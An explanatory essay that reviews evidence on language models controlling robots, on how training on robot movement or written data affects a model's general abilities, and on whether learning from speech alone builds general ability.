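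In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT professor Phillip Isola describes a language model that controls a robot directly, using it as a tool much as it might use a calculator or a web browser. The model runs in a data centre and isn't tuned to one kind of machine, so any robot with an internet connection could become more capable overnight without new sensors, motors or chips. Isola concedes that these robots perform far worse than dedicated systems and that the delay between commands is long. But if robots improve this way, the body contributes almost nothing to the intelligence that controls it.

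### The Robot Intelligence Index

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November, brings many such tests together. Its Robot Intelligence Index gives each robot policy a rating, based on which systems outscore which on the same benchmarks. As in chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring the other system:

*odds that A outscores B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) ÷ 400)*

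Language models hold the top two places in the index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November successor to GPT-6 Astra, has a rating of 2,051. π0, the best policy in October 2024, has about 1,250. The difference of roughly 800 points favors GPT-6.2 Astra over π0 by odds of about 100 to 1.

Playground finds that the leading policy's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. They rose more than ninefold in the latest three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve. Nine of the top ten policies came out in those three months.

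Odds can make progress look larger than it is. If the leader's odds against π0 double from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1, its share of wins rises only from about 98 to about 99 per cent. Playground also reports a more tangible measure, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Both measures show the acceleration. But Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart, account for 281 points, most of the recent rise, so the five-week figure depends heavily on two products. Playground also offers to evaluate developers' models, which gives it a commercial interest in attention to its rankings.

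Language models usually control robots by writing code, and models with higher scores on coding benchmarks mostly had higher robot ratings too. Across 21 models and 13 coding benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This is what one would expect if robots get their ability from general models.

The newest leaders fit this pattern less well. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 190 points higher. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction hardly reduces the gap. Playground believes that the laboratories have been fine-tuning their models for robot use, although its public results can't confirm this. The Hindustan Times, by contrast, describes Astra as a model not designed to interact with the physical world. If Playground is right, some of the recent gain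 came from training aimed at robots, and the case that robot ability simply comes from general ability is weaker for the top models than for those in the middle of the table. Even then, the laboratories would have added the robot training to models that were already highly capable.

Playground reports that the top language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on the real robots of RoboDojo-RC. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model use. Playground also projects its trends into next year, and these projections are much less certain than its measurements of present trends.

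The ratings don't separate planning from movement, since a system can outscore another by understanding the task better or by handling the objects better. Precision tasks come closest to isolating movement. Playground recorded no measurable progress on them in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds within three months.

### A simulated humanoid

Two days after Playground's article, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a whole simulated humanoid. The robot is a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models direct it by writing and running code, while a separate controller keeps it balanced.

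There are ten tasks:

- **Reasoning, then acting:** play a given melody on a toy piano; play Black's checkmate in one move on a chessboard; add a number on an abacus.
- **Picking up and placing:** carry a box to a shelf; put a dish in a dishwasher; load laundry into a washing machine.
- **Assembly and tools:** fit a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor; pour water through a coffee dripper; water potted plants.
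- **Mobility:** walk to a goal without moving the packages in the way.

For each task, a model first gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it has written, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, with a different room, lighting and layout each time, and starts every attempt from a copy of those files. A full success scores 100 and partial progress earns part of that. The overall score is the average over the ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, lists the results for all nine models:

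| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, including every attempt at the piano, the abacus and the conveyor. All nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. When a model managed to put the box on the shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of gripping it with its fingers. In an extra test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke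 it at least once despite being told it was fragile.

The results suggest the models can work out what to do and can press keys or slide beads accurately, but can't yet grasp with fingers. They also didn't have to keep the robot upright, which is the hardest part of moving a humanoid. Only general models were tested, so the scores don't show whether a dedicated robot model would have loaded the laundry.

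A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had previewed AA-Robotics, a test in which language models controlled physical robot arms in its laboratory. The models worked with real objects, and the movement software had less to do because an arm doesn't have to walk or balance. The later test adds walking and a second hand but doesn't use real objects.

Robocurve's work with physical arms shows how much the controls matter. Robocurve asked the same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to stand three bottles upright, first with the original controls and then with new ones that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. A low score on a robot test may therefore reflect slow controls as much as a lack of ability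 in the model.

### The argument from mathematics

Mathematics offers evidence that doesn't involve robots. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two months earlier, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

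A system that has never handled an object has got this far in mathematics, which counts against some versions of the embodiment argument, those implying that abstract thought has to develop out of handling things. Mathematics is possibly the field that depends least on a body, but the companies' models reached a high level of general ability without first learning in a robot body. They also write software and answer questions on almost any subject, and those from OpenAI and Anthropic now lead the robot-control rankings.

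The proofs do fit the weaker claim that a system needs to act and get feedback, since a proof-checking program gives it many chances to do both. Ma and Narayanan's argument for grounding without embodiment allows for this.

### Bodies in the training data

Defenders of embodiment can correctly reply, as with the ripe banana, that these models benefited from human bodies rather than their own. When RT-2 picked out a rock as an improvised hammer, it relied on a record of what people had learned by using tools. But this means a robot is worth building only to provide what such records leave out.

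People rarely write down how hard they grip a glass or how their wrist turns as they fold a shirt, so text leaves out a good deal about movement and touch. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, points out in the Hindustan Times that a person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, while robot hands lack that sensitivity. Companies are now paying to collect the missing data. Maniformer, a Chinese firm that ChinaTalk visited at the Austin conference, has collected more than a million hours of data from people's hands, without using talking robots, partly by paying people about $12 an hour to do housework with special grippers.

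Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, thinks physical data does more than teach movements. He told Understanding Robots about a worry in his field that all the generalisation was coming from the language model, with only a thin layer of robotics added on top. His company's GEN-1.5 model eased that worry for him. When asked to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper first, although nobody had told it to. Robocurve repeated the test the next day with Claude Opus 5, a general model, directly controlling the arm. Claude also completed the task, but it took seven minutes, while GEN-1.5 took seven seconds. On this task, general training was enough for a model to work out that the paper had to come off, and the physical data added speed. GEN-1.5 combines language-model training with physical data, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed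 to that insight.

### Simulation and reality

Many of the best results come from simulations, which can be easier than the real world in ways that favour language models. Berman and colleagues paused their simulation whenever a model was computing its next command. This was a sensible way to test what the models could do without a time limit, but a real robot would have fallen over before the first command arrived. Balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 commands a second. The models produced between 0.2 and 0.4, so they would need to be at least 200 times faster.

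Different problems appeared when the team tested the models in a real office on a four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot already had a trained walking controller, so the models only had to steer. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a small bin, judged that it was out of the way, then walked the robot into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast was looking for a table with a blue X on it, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and charged at the door until someone stopped the robot. No model completed a loop of the corridors. The team ran few real-world trials, and newer models now lead the rankings, but the failures were in sight and memory, which the general model is supposed to handle.

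ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보…"집안 일 성공률 12%"* (2026) reports, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, that robots succeeded at 89.4 per cent of tasks in controlled simulations but safely completed only about 12 per cent of household tasks. Household work is more complicated than most benchmark tasks, so the move from simulation to the real world may not explain the whole difference.

This reply applies to robot builders too. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, in which a humanoid that has practised in simulation performs a spectacular routine until it meets an unexpected kerb. Simulation exaggerates the abilities of the athletic humanoids that make embodiment look so promising, as well as what language models can do with a body.

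### Planning and movement

The hardest objection to answer is that a language model may plan well and still depend on specialised controllers for movement. Much of the industry divides the work this way. Epoch AI expects general models to play a growing part in understanding a task, deciding where objects belong and tracking progress, but it finds that the best results on harder tasks still come from models fine-tuned on task-specific data.

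Berman and colleagues tested the division directly by letting language models control the same robots in several ways. Without a pretrained controller, no language model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. On the kitchen tasks, the models did far better when MolmoAct, a pretrained controller, proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, which was well trained for these tasks, because the language models interfered with movements that would have worked. General ability did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct had no training for and could never complete alone. The strongest language models succeeded at these some of the time by recognising when the controller was going wrong.

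In the same study, the team gave the models a cursor that they could move over the camera image to get the identity and distance of whatever was at that point. With this tool, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten kitchen tasks under direct control rose from 6 to 32 per cent, so part of what looks like clumsiness comes from poor information about where things are.

Specialised controllers struggle with long tasks. In LADDER, a test from NVIDIA and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, a robot has to carry out several actions in a row. Fakti's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best general models complete about a third of the sequences of eight to ten actions. If the actions succeed independently, each one succeeds nearly 90 per cent of the time, since 0.9 to the ninth power is about 0.39. A leading dedicated robot model could move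 one object but almost never completed five or more actions, so good movement evidently isn't enough without something to keep track of the job.

Robots' Last Exam, which first published results on 28 November 2026, shows the opposite weakness. It tests models on whole jobs in simulation, such as preparing a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn* (2026) describes two versions of the test. When the models controlled free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one. When they controlled a simulated Astribot S1, with two arms and the limits of a real machine, none of the nine models completed any. The jobs were the same, so the difference is good evidence that a body adds difficulties that planning can't remove.

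Language models may get around some of these difficulties by writing the controllers themselves, though they don't do this well without human-designed building blocks. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an agent that combines several candidate programs into one. Even with only low-level building blocks, it matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. In June 2026 NVIDIA went further with a system described in HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help*. General coding agents wrote control code, ran it on physical arms, studied the camera footage and errors, and tried again. Within eight attempts per subtask, they reached 99 per cent success on jobs such as cutting zip ties and seating graphics cards in their slots. One agent needed nearly five hours to solve a task, and eight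 working in parallel needed about two.

NVIDIA's result weakens the claim that precise movement has to come from a specialised model, but it supports the idea that a system has to try things in the world and learn from the outcome. The agents put what they learned into the control code. AA-Robotics-Sim works similarly, since a model carries only its own files from practice into the scored attempts. In both cases, the robot got better at its job while the general model's weights didn't change.

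## What training on robot data does to a model's general abilities

The agents that seated NVIDIA's graphics cards got better at the job without any change to their models' weights. Training a model on robot data does change its weights, so comparing its scores on general tests before and after is a fairly direct way to check whether its general abilities improved. In the scores that several teams have published, models that learned to output movements usually did worse after training, and some scored close to zero. Models that learned to write answers about physical scenes mostly kept their scores, and one gained almost ten points on university-level questions. But none of these teams gave the same general tests to a matched model trained without the robot data, so their results can't show that the robot data caused a gain.

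### PaLM-E

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) mixed a small amount of robot data into the training of a large general model. They started from Google's language model PaLM, using versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and added an image encoder with 4 to 22 billion more. PaLM-E's output was always text. If someone in a kitchen said they had spilled a drink, the model used the camera image to write the next step, such as finding a sponge. A separate policy then moved the robot's arm.

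Robot data made up 8.9 per cent of the mixture. Almost all the rest was images with captions or questions, and plain text from Wikipedia made up about half a per cent.

PaLM-E became well known for positive transfer, which Driess and colleagues measured as improvement on robot tasks. In one simulation, a robot had to plan how to grasp and stack blocks, with only 320 training examples of each kind of plan. A model trained on that robot's data alone succeeded on 31 per cent of the grasping plans and 33 per cent of the stacking plans. Training on the full mixture, which added web data and data from two other robots, raised these rates to 74 and 75 per cent. This is good evidence that general data helps robots, but it doesn't show whether robot data helps a general model.

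The language scores are better evidence on that question. Driess and colleagues ran 21 standard language tests on PaLM and on the PaLM-E models built from it. Four require the model to produce its own answer, for example to a trivia question, and the other 17 test understanding.

| Size of the original PaLM | Producing answers, before and after | Understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.4 → 4.1 | 64.7 → 55.0 |
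| 62 billion | 47.8 → 18.4 | 72.3 → 69.2 |
| 540 billion | 53.8 → 51.7 | 78.2 → 78.5 |

The smallest model lost most of its ability to produce answers, while the largest lost very little. I would not attribute much of this loss to the robot data, which made up only a small part of the training mixture.

The more likely cause is that the training included almost no plain text. Driess and colleagues could have settled this by training a version on the same mixture without the robot data, but they didn't.

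The largest PaLM-E avoided most of the forgetting, but it didn't gain much either. It set a record of 66.1 on OK-VQA, a set of picture questions that require outside knowledge. However, it was also the largest vision-language model reported at the time, and its training data included OK-VQA's training questions. Either fact could explain the record without the robot data.

### Losses after training on movements

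PaLM-E wrote its plans in words. Most VLAs have to output the movements themselves, and the losses are then much worse.

In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two small VLMs on robot recordings and tested them during training on four sets of questions about images. One set, POPE, consists of questions about whether particular objects appear in a photograph. Training on robot recordings alone reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's POPE score from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. Scores still fell steeply when the team tried co-training, with one general question about an image for every robot example.

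The model scored 0.04 per cent, probably because it had stopped answering yes or no. Poor vision alone wouldn't explain the score, since POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing would get about half of them right. The model might still have recognised the objects, but a test that needs an answer in words can't detect that.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found a similar collapse in VLAs from other laboratories. OpenVLA's developers made it by training Prismatic, a seven-billion-parameter VLM, on a large collection of robot recordings. Prismatic scored 42.5 on questions about text in pictures and 54.6 on questions about science diagrams. OpenVLA scored zero on both, and on eight of the other ten tests.

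On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, OpenVLA scored zero in English but 43.0 in Chinese, where Prismatic had scored 55.7. OpenVLA couldn't have achieved that Chinese score if it had lost its understanding of pictures. Its English score may be zero because its robot instructions were in English, so it learned to respond to English questions with movements instead of answers. Part of what researchers call forgetting may therefore be a habit of answering in the wrong form.

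A related model, ECoT, scored at or near zero on ten of the twelve tests, even though it was trained to write out its reasoning before each movement. Hancock and colleagues also tested two VLAs whose developers had used co-training. π0.5 did badly on nearly every test, while MolmoAct scored 57.5 on text in pictures but only 2.0 on science diagrams. The comparison doesn't include the models these two started from, so it doesn't show how much ability either lost.

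The lack of a matched model matters less for losses like OpenVLA's than it would for gains. When a model trains only on robot recordings and its score drops to zero, no other data in the mixture could have caused the drop.

X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a less extreme case. The company started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained it on nine movement examples for every example with a written answer. The written examples came from a pool of about 90 million, including 12 million that the team had generated from its robot recordings, with questions about where an object was, how far a task had progressed and what the robot should do next.

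The trained model's score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell by 15.0 points, from 59.2 to 44.2. On ERQA, which tests reasoning about scenes that a robot might face, it fell from 38.3 to 32.8. Three other scores rose:

- Pointing to an object in a robot's camera view went from 9.0 to 30.8.
- Choosing a sensible place to put an object (Where2Place) went from 4.0 to 15.0.
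- Understanding scenes in which a robot handles things (EO-Bench) went from 20.8 to 24.7.

The report's summary says the model "preserves broad vision-language ability", which is hard to reconcile with the drop in its RealWorldQA score. Later, the team describes the loss as a reasonable trade-off for a model whose main purpose is to act.

The gains probably came from the written questions rather than the movements. In early trials that included too few questions made from robot recordings, movement training substantially lowered the model's scores on images from a robot's point of view. The team added the 12 million examples to counteract this. It also built the pointing test from robot recordings, so the largest gain was on material very similar to the training data.

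### Gains after training on written answers

The best general results come from a model that doesn't output motor commands. *MiMo-Embodied* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model trained to answer questions about robots and driving. The model can identify which part of a pot to hold, mark a free space on a table or give the reason a car should stop.

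On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU exam, the model's score rose by 9.71 points, from 42.37 to 52.08. On a version that puts the question inside the image, it rose by 9.89 points, from 35.95 to 45.84. Scores on four of the other six general tests also rose, by between one and about four points. Scores fell by half a point on Mantis, which uses several images at once, and by 2.6 points on VLMs are Blind, a test of simple visual details.

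These are large gains for a small model, but its training contained much more than robot data:

1. The first stage combined robot-related questions with general data from the original model's own training, including mathematics and science problems that need long chains of reasoning.
2. The second stage added questions about driving.
3. The third added worked examples that reason step by step.
4. The fourth used reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers to each question, and training made the better ones more likely.

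Careful reasoning helps with university exam questions, and the model practised it directly in the third and fourth stages. Hao and colleagues think reasoning and counting probably improved because the model recognised objects and structure in finer detail. That may be part of the explanation, although the drop in its score on VLMs are Blind is evidence against it.

The team ran controlled comparisons but reported them only for robot and driving tests. Training on robot questions raised the average robot score from 47.7 to 57.4 but barely changed the driving score, which went from 32.7 to 32.3. Training on driving questions raised the driving score from 32.7 to 57.4 and lowered the robot score from 47.7 to 44.5. Robot and driving tasks both require finding objects, judging distances and anticipating what will happen next. Since training on robot questions didn't improve driving, it would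 be surprising if it had added ten points on a university exam.

Hao and colleagues also trained a model on robot and driving questions together, keeping the total amount of training about the same. It scored 59.2 on robots, 1.8 points higher than with robot training alone, and 55.2 on driving, 2.2 points lower than with driving training alone. The full four-stage model scored higher on both, at 63.7 and 63.4, but it also had extra reasoning training. These results support the paper's claim of strong positive transfer between the two subjects less than one would expect. To find out how robot data affected the MMMU-Pro score, the team would need to repeat all four stages with more general questions in place of the robot and driving ones.

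Embodied-R1.5, the model from Yuan and colleagues whose general scores stayed roughly the same, also writes all its answers as ordinary text, including positions in an image, which it gives as pairs of numbers between 0 and 1,000. To control a robot, the team attaches a separate small network that turns the model's internal state into movement. They found that this network needed little robot data because the model could already interpret physical scenes. This is a benefit of the text training for robot control, not for the model's general abilities.

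The table collects the main results. VLM2VLA is Hancock and colleagues' own model, which lost far less than OpenVLA.

| Model | Training data | Test | Before and after | Did robot data cause the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-E, smallest | 8.9% robot data, the rest mostly images with text | Producing answers in words | 32.4 → 4.1 | Probably not for the most part |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained by Yu and colleagues | Movements only | POPE | 88.87 → 0.04 | Yes |
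| OpenVLA | Movements only | Text in pictures | 42.5 → 0 | Yes |
| VLM2VLA | Movements written in words | Text in pictures | 68.9 → 64.9 | Yes |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | Nine movement examples to one written | RealWorldQA | 59.2 → 44.2 | Probably |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | The same | Where2Place | 4.0 → 15.0 | Probably the written questions, not the movements |
| MiMo-Embodied | Robot, driving, general and reasoning data, all written | MMMU-Pro | 42.37 → 52.08 | Unknown |
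| Embodied-R1.5 | Robot and general data, all written | Seven vision tests | Little change overall | Unknown |

### Why movements do more damage

Forgetting follows from the way training works. For each batch of examples, the computer works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and training moves the weights a small step against it. The effect of one small step of robot training on general tasks is then roughly:

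*change in general error ≈ −step size × (general gradient · robot gradient)*

The dot stands for a product that is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite directions and zero when they are at right angles. Robot training improves general ability if this product is positive and harms it if the product is negative.

X Square Robot measured something close to this and found that the updates from written examples were largely at right angles to the updates from movements. So in that model, a single step of learning to move did little to help or hurt the written tasks. But the formula holds only for small steps. Over hundreds of thousands of them, the weights can drift so far that the old abilities no longer work, unless general examples keep pulling them back. The measurement also gives no evidence that learning movements teaches a model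 much about describing the world, even though many of the written examples were about the same robot scenes.

Hancock and colleagues emphasise that movement data is unfamiliar to a language model. Many VLAs represent movements with the tokens that the original model uses least. Before any robot training, Google's Gemma 3 gave much higher probabilities to movements written in words than to the same movements written in rare tokens. A model has to change more to produce something it finds very unlikely, and bigger changes risk losing more of what it learned earlier.

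The results fit the idea that training on movement commands harms a model's general abilities and training on written answers does not, but the two kinds of training also differ in other ways. Teams that train on written answers usually include plenty of general data, while the models with the worst losses were trained without any. None of these studies trained the same model twice on the same robot scenes, once with movements as the answers and once with descriptions.

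The share of general data doesn't fully explain these results either. General data made up half of Yu and colleagues' mixture, yet their scores still fell steeply. Written examples made up only a tenth of X Square Robot's mixture, but its model kept about three quarters of its RealWorldQA score. The company used very large batches, so each training step still included about 800 written examples, drawn from a varied pool. The content of the general data seems to matter as well as the amount. PaLM-E's mixture was more than 90 per cent general but had very little plain text, and the small version lost its ability to answer plain-text questions.

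Model size probably matters too. Apart from PaLM-E, all the models here have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and in PaLM-E the loss of general abilities shrank sharply as the model grew. If the large laboratories are fine-tuning their leading models for robots, as Playground suspects, those models may lose very little. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from three sizes of one 2023 model. The largest PaLM-E's results also suggest that avoiding forgetting is not enough to improve a model's general abilities.

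### Writing movements in words and changing fewer weights

Hancock and colleagues' remedy was to make robot data look like the text that a language model already knows. They prepared the data and trained the model as follows:

1. Gemini, Google's general model, split each robot recording into subtasks, such as moving to an object.
2. For each subtask, Gemini wrote a rough plan, such as moving down and slightly forward. The recorded movements went into the data as ordinary numbers in text.
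3. The team trained Gemma 3, in its 12-billion-parameter version, to write the subtask, the plan and the numbers when given a camera image and an instruction.

They also limited how much the training could change the model, using a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original table of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

*new weights = W + B × A*

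If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. B could have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Training would then adjust only 128,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many as W holds. A and B can alter the model in only a few directions, so most of what it learned earlier stays in place.

The resulting model, VLM2VLA, was trained without any general data and kept at least 85 per cent of Gemma's score on every test. Nine of the twelve scores fell, most by less than eight points. The other three rose: ChartQA (questions about charts) from 55.1 to 58.3, MMStar from 46.3 to 48.0 and MME from 1,182 to 1,392.

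The team also trained a second version of the model in the same way on the same recordings, but replaced the digits in the movements with ten rare tokens. All three of its scores were below Gemma's, and ChartQA dropped to 41.8. Both versions saw the same robot scenes, so seeing them can't have raised the first version's scores. Practice at writing digits may have helped, since charts are full of numbers.

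The two versions had similar scores on most of the other tests. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA was the main reason the model kept its general abilities. They are probably right, but they didn't train a version in which all the weights could change, and both versions still wrote their subtasks and plans in words, which may also have helped. ECoT offers some support for their conclusion. It learned from the same collection of robot recordings and also wrote out its reasoning, but it was trained without LoRA and lost nearly all of its general abilities. The comparison is loose because ECoT started from a different and smaller VLM.

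Describing movements in ordinary words made more difference to the robot's performance. In one task, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who wasn't in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the version with rare tokens. However, the method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, and the robot can't rotate its hand. LoRA and describing movements in words reduce the loss of general ability, but the results give no good evidence that either method adds to it.

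### Co-training

Co-training reduces the drift directly, because the general examples correct some of the damage at every training step. As Hancock and colleagues point out, it is expensive, and finding the right proportions of general and robot data can take many training runs, each followed by tests on real robots.

Co-training is the only remedy that can clearly raise general scores above where they started, because the model also learns from new general data. Any such gain should be attributed to that data until a matched comparison shows otherwise. For example, MiMo-Embodied's training reasonably included mathematics and reasoning problems, but their inclusion makes it impossible to tell what the robot questions contributed to its exam results.

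### Separate networks

Another way to protect a model's general abilities is to freeze it, which means keeping its weights fixed during training. Driess and colleagues froze the language model in PaLM-E and trained only the part that feeds images into it. The frozen versions kept all of PaLM's language scores. But on VQAv2, the standard set of questions about photographs, the smallest frozen version scored 70.3, while the version with trainable weights scored 76.2. Freezing also caused problems on some robot tasks.

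Yu and colleagues avoid this compromise by using two copies of the same VLM. One stays frozen, and the other learns to control the robot:

1. Both copies receive the camera image and the instruction. The trainable copy also receives the robot's own state, such as the angles of its joints.
2. At every layer of the network, the trainable copy can draw on what the frozen copy has computed. The frozen copy uses only its own results.
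3. Another network takes the trainable copy's output and turns it into smooth movement.

With Qwen3-VL-4B, the pair succeeded at 64.5 per cent of simulated tasks, compared with 55.2 per cent for a single trained copy. The extra size doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a single model with twice as many parameters succeeded at only 56.3 per cent. Training both copies lowered the pair's success rate to 58.8 per cent. On a real robot arm, the pair picked up a block of an unfamiliar colour in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with 9 for the single copy.

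So the robot does better when it can use an intact general model. But the frozen copy is the same VLM the team started with, so its general scores can't fall or rise.

X Square Robot's experiments suggest that protecting a model too much can make it worse at controlling robots. The company blocked part of the training signal so that errors in the final, continuous movements could no longer change the VLM. This gave a very slight advantage on questions about images, but average progress on five real-robot tasks was 31.9 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent when all the signals could reach the VLM. Yu and colleagues' design may avoid this problem because it leaves a whole second copy free to adapt.

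### Merging weights

Merging repairs the damage after training. Aissi and colleagues merged π0.5 with PaliGemma, the VLM it was built on, and recovered most of the lost ability. This is also preservation, because the merge draws on the saved PaliGemma weights. A merged model could in principle also outperform PaliGemma by combining its knowledge with anything π0.5 had learned about the visible world from robot data. On questions about photographs, however, the merged model scored 5.1 points below PaliGemma.

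## Whether learning from speech adds general ability

Speech looks more promising than motor commands as a source of general ability because it is already language. Children learn to talk before they learn to read, and a talking robot hears speech wherever it works. So far, though, training on text has helped models with speech much more than the reverse. Models that learn from audio alone improve very slowly, and models that start from text usually answer written questions better than spoken ones. One team compared training on speech and text with training on text alone, and found that adding speech made almost no difference to the model's written answers.

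### Where the reasoning takes place

In a chain like Andrea's, the text model does all the reasoning. It receives no audio, and its owner can replace it with a better model without changing the rest of the chain. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, according to *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (吕, 2026). It was slow, lost the speaker's tone and any background noise, and couldn't laugh or sing.

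A second design extends a text model to audio. As in a vision-language model, an encoder converts the input into the form the text model uses for words, and the text model then trains further on speech. The text model still does the reasoning, with weights learned mostly from text. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the output of these models has changed. Early models produced only audio tokens, and later ones wrote out words before the audio. In many recent ones, the main network writes only text, and a separate network converts it to speech. Performance improved as the models became more like ordinary text models.

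The third design uses no text. Typically, an encoder cuts a recording into short slices and assigns each slice to one of a few hundred sounds. A network then learns to predict the next sound, much as a language model predicts the next token. Any grammar, facts or reasoning the network has must come from the recordings, so only this design tests whether speech alone can produce general ability.

Some products mix these designs. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, has a voice model that can listen and talk at the same time. 吕 reports that it passes hard questions to a general model in the background (GPT-5.5 at launch). According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Prism, a voice model from the start-up Rime, drafts each reply as text so that call centres can check it first.

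### Learning from audio alone

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) estimated how much computing an audio-only model would need to match a text model's English. They trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on a collection of about 160,000 hours of speech, and compared them with Pythia text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

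They first fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data:

*error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. For speech, the fitted values were 0.25 for α and 0.24 for β, compared with 0.35 for both in an earlier fit for text. Ten times as much data therefore shrinks the last term by about 42 per cent for speech and about 55 per cent for text.

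Lower error went with better scores on three language tests. In the grammar test, the model has to give a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The other two, Topic Cloze and Story Cloze, ask it to prefer the right ending of a short story. In Topic Cloze the wrong ending comes from a different story, while in Story Cloze it is on topic and only common sense rules it out. Until the scores approached their ceiling, they followed a simple law:

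*score ∝ compute^γ*

On grammar, γ was 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much compute would therefore multiply a text model's score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16, which would raise a score of 60 per cent to 70 per cent. A speech model would need about 1,400 times as much compute, or 10^(0.066 ÷ 0.021), to make the same gain. The same calculation gives a factor of about 36 for Topic Cloze and 500 for Story Cloze.

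Cuervo and Marxer summarise this by saying that linguistic performance improves up to three orders of magnitude more slowly in speech models. Under their law, the gap grows with scale rather than staying at a fixed factor of a thousand. Each time a text model's compute increases tenfold, a speech model needs 1,400 times more compute to match the improvement. After two such increases, the speech model needs nearly two million times the compute it started with.

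I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since a small change in either exponent changes it a lot. Cuervo and Marxer think their extrapolation is optimistic for speech, partly because scores level off near the maximum and because Pythia's training wasn't the most efficient use of its compute. But Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, point out that the 2024 study kept the same training settings at every scale, which may have made speech seem to need more compute than it does.

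The scores were low. Cuervo and Marxer's best model scored 61.3 per cent on grammar and 56.7 on Story Cloze, where guessing gets 50. The largest Pythia model they used scored 80.0 and 76.2.

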